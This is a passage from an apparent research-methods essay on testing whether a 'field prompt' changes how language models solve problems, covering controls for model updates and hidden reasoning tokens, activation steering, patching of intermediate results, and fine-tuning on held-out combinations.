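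A company may update its model without notice, so the tester should request a fixed version if one is available and mix the four prompts together instead of running each type on a different day. Each problem needs a new conversation with memory switched off. If the model writes reasoning that the company hides, an instruction to give only the answer doesn't remove the written logic chain. Some interfaces report how many hidden tokens the model wrote, and the tester should check that this number is zero or at least similar for all four prompts.

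Nobody outside the company that makes a closed model can search its full training data or patch its intermediate results. These tests are worth running on an open model, but the findings apply only to that model. If the field prompt improves a closed model's answers but has no effect on any open model, how the prompt works remains unknown.

### Results that would count for the claim

The modest claim is that a field prompt produces a distinctive and useful mode of behaviour. This claim would gain real support if the field prompt beat the abstract and physics prompts on new problems in a preregistered test, with several wordings and on more than one model. To attribute the improvement to an internal state, the tester would also have to show that adding the field vector reproduces it with neutral prompts better than adding the control vectors does, and that subtracting the field vector removes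 it.

To support the claim that the model does not use a logic chain, patching would have to show that swapping an intermediate result changes the answer in the expected way under the plain prompt but not under the field prompt. The model would also have to be at least as accurate under the field prompt. If it then recovered faster from disturbances under that prompt, this would favour an attractor over other explanations without a chain.

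Stored procedures are the hardest kind of template to exclude, because a model's training text contains examples of so many. A tester could fine-tune a model on invented operations and leave out one combination, much as Zhao and colleagues did with letters. If the model then solved the missing combination with a field prompt but not with control prompts of the same length, it could not have learned a ready-made procedure for that combination. It might still have combined procedures for the separate operations, which the tester could check by patching the result of the first operation.
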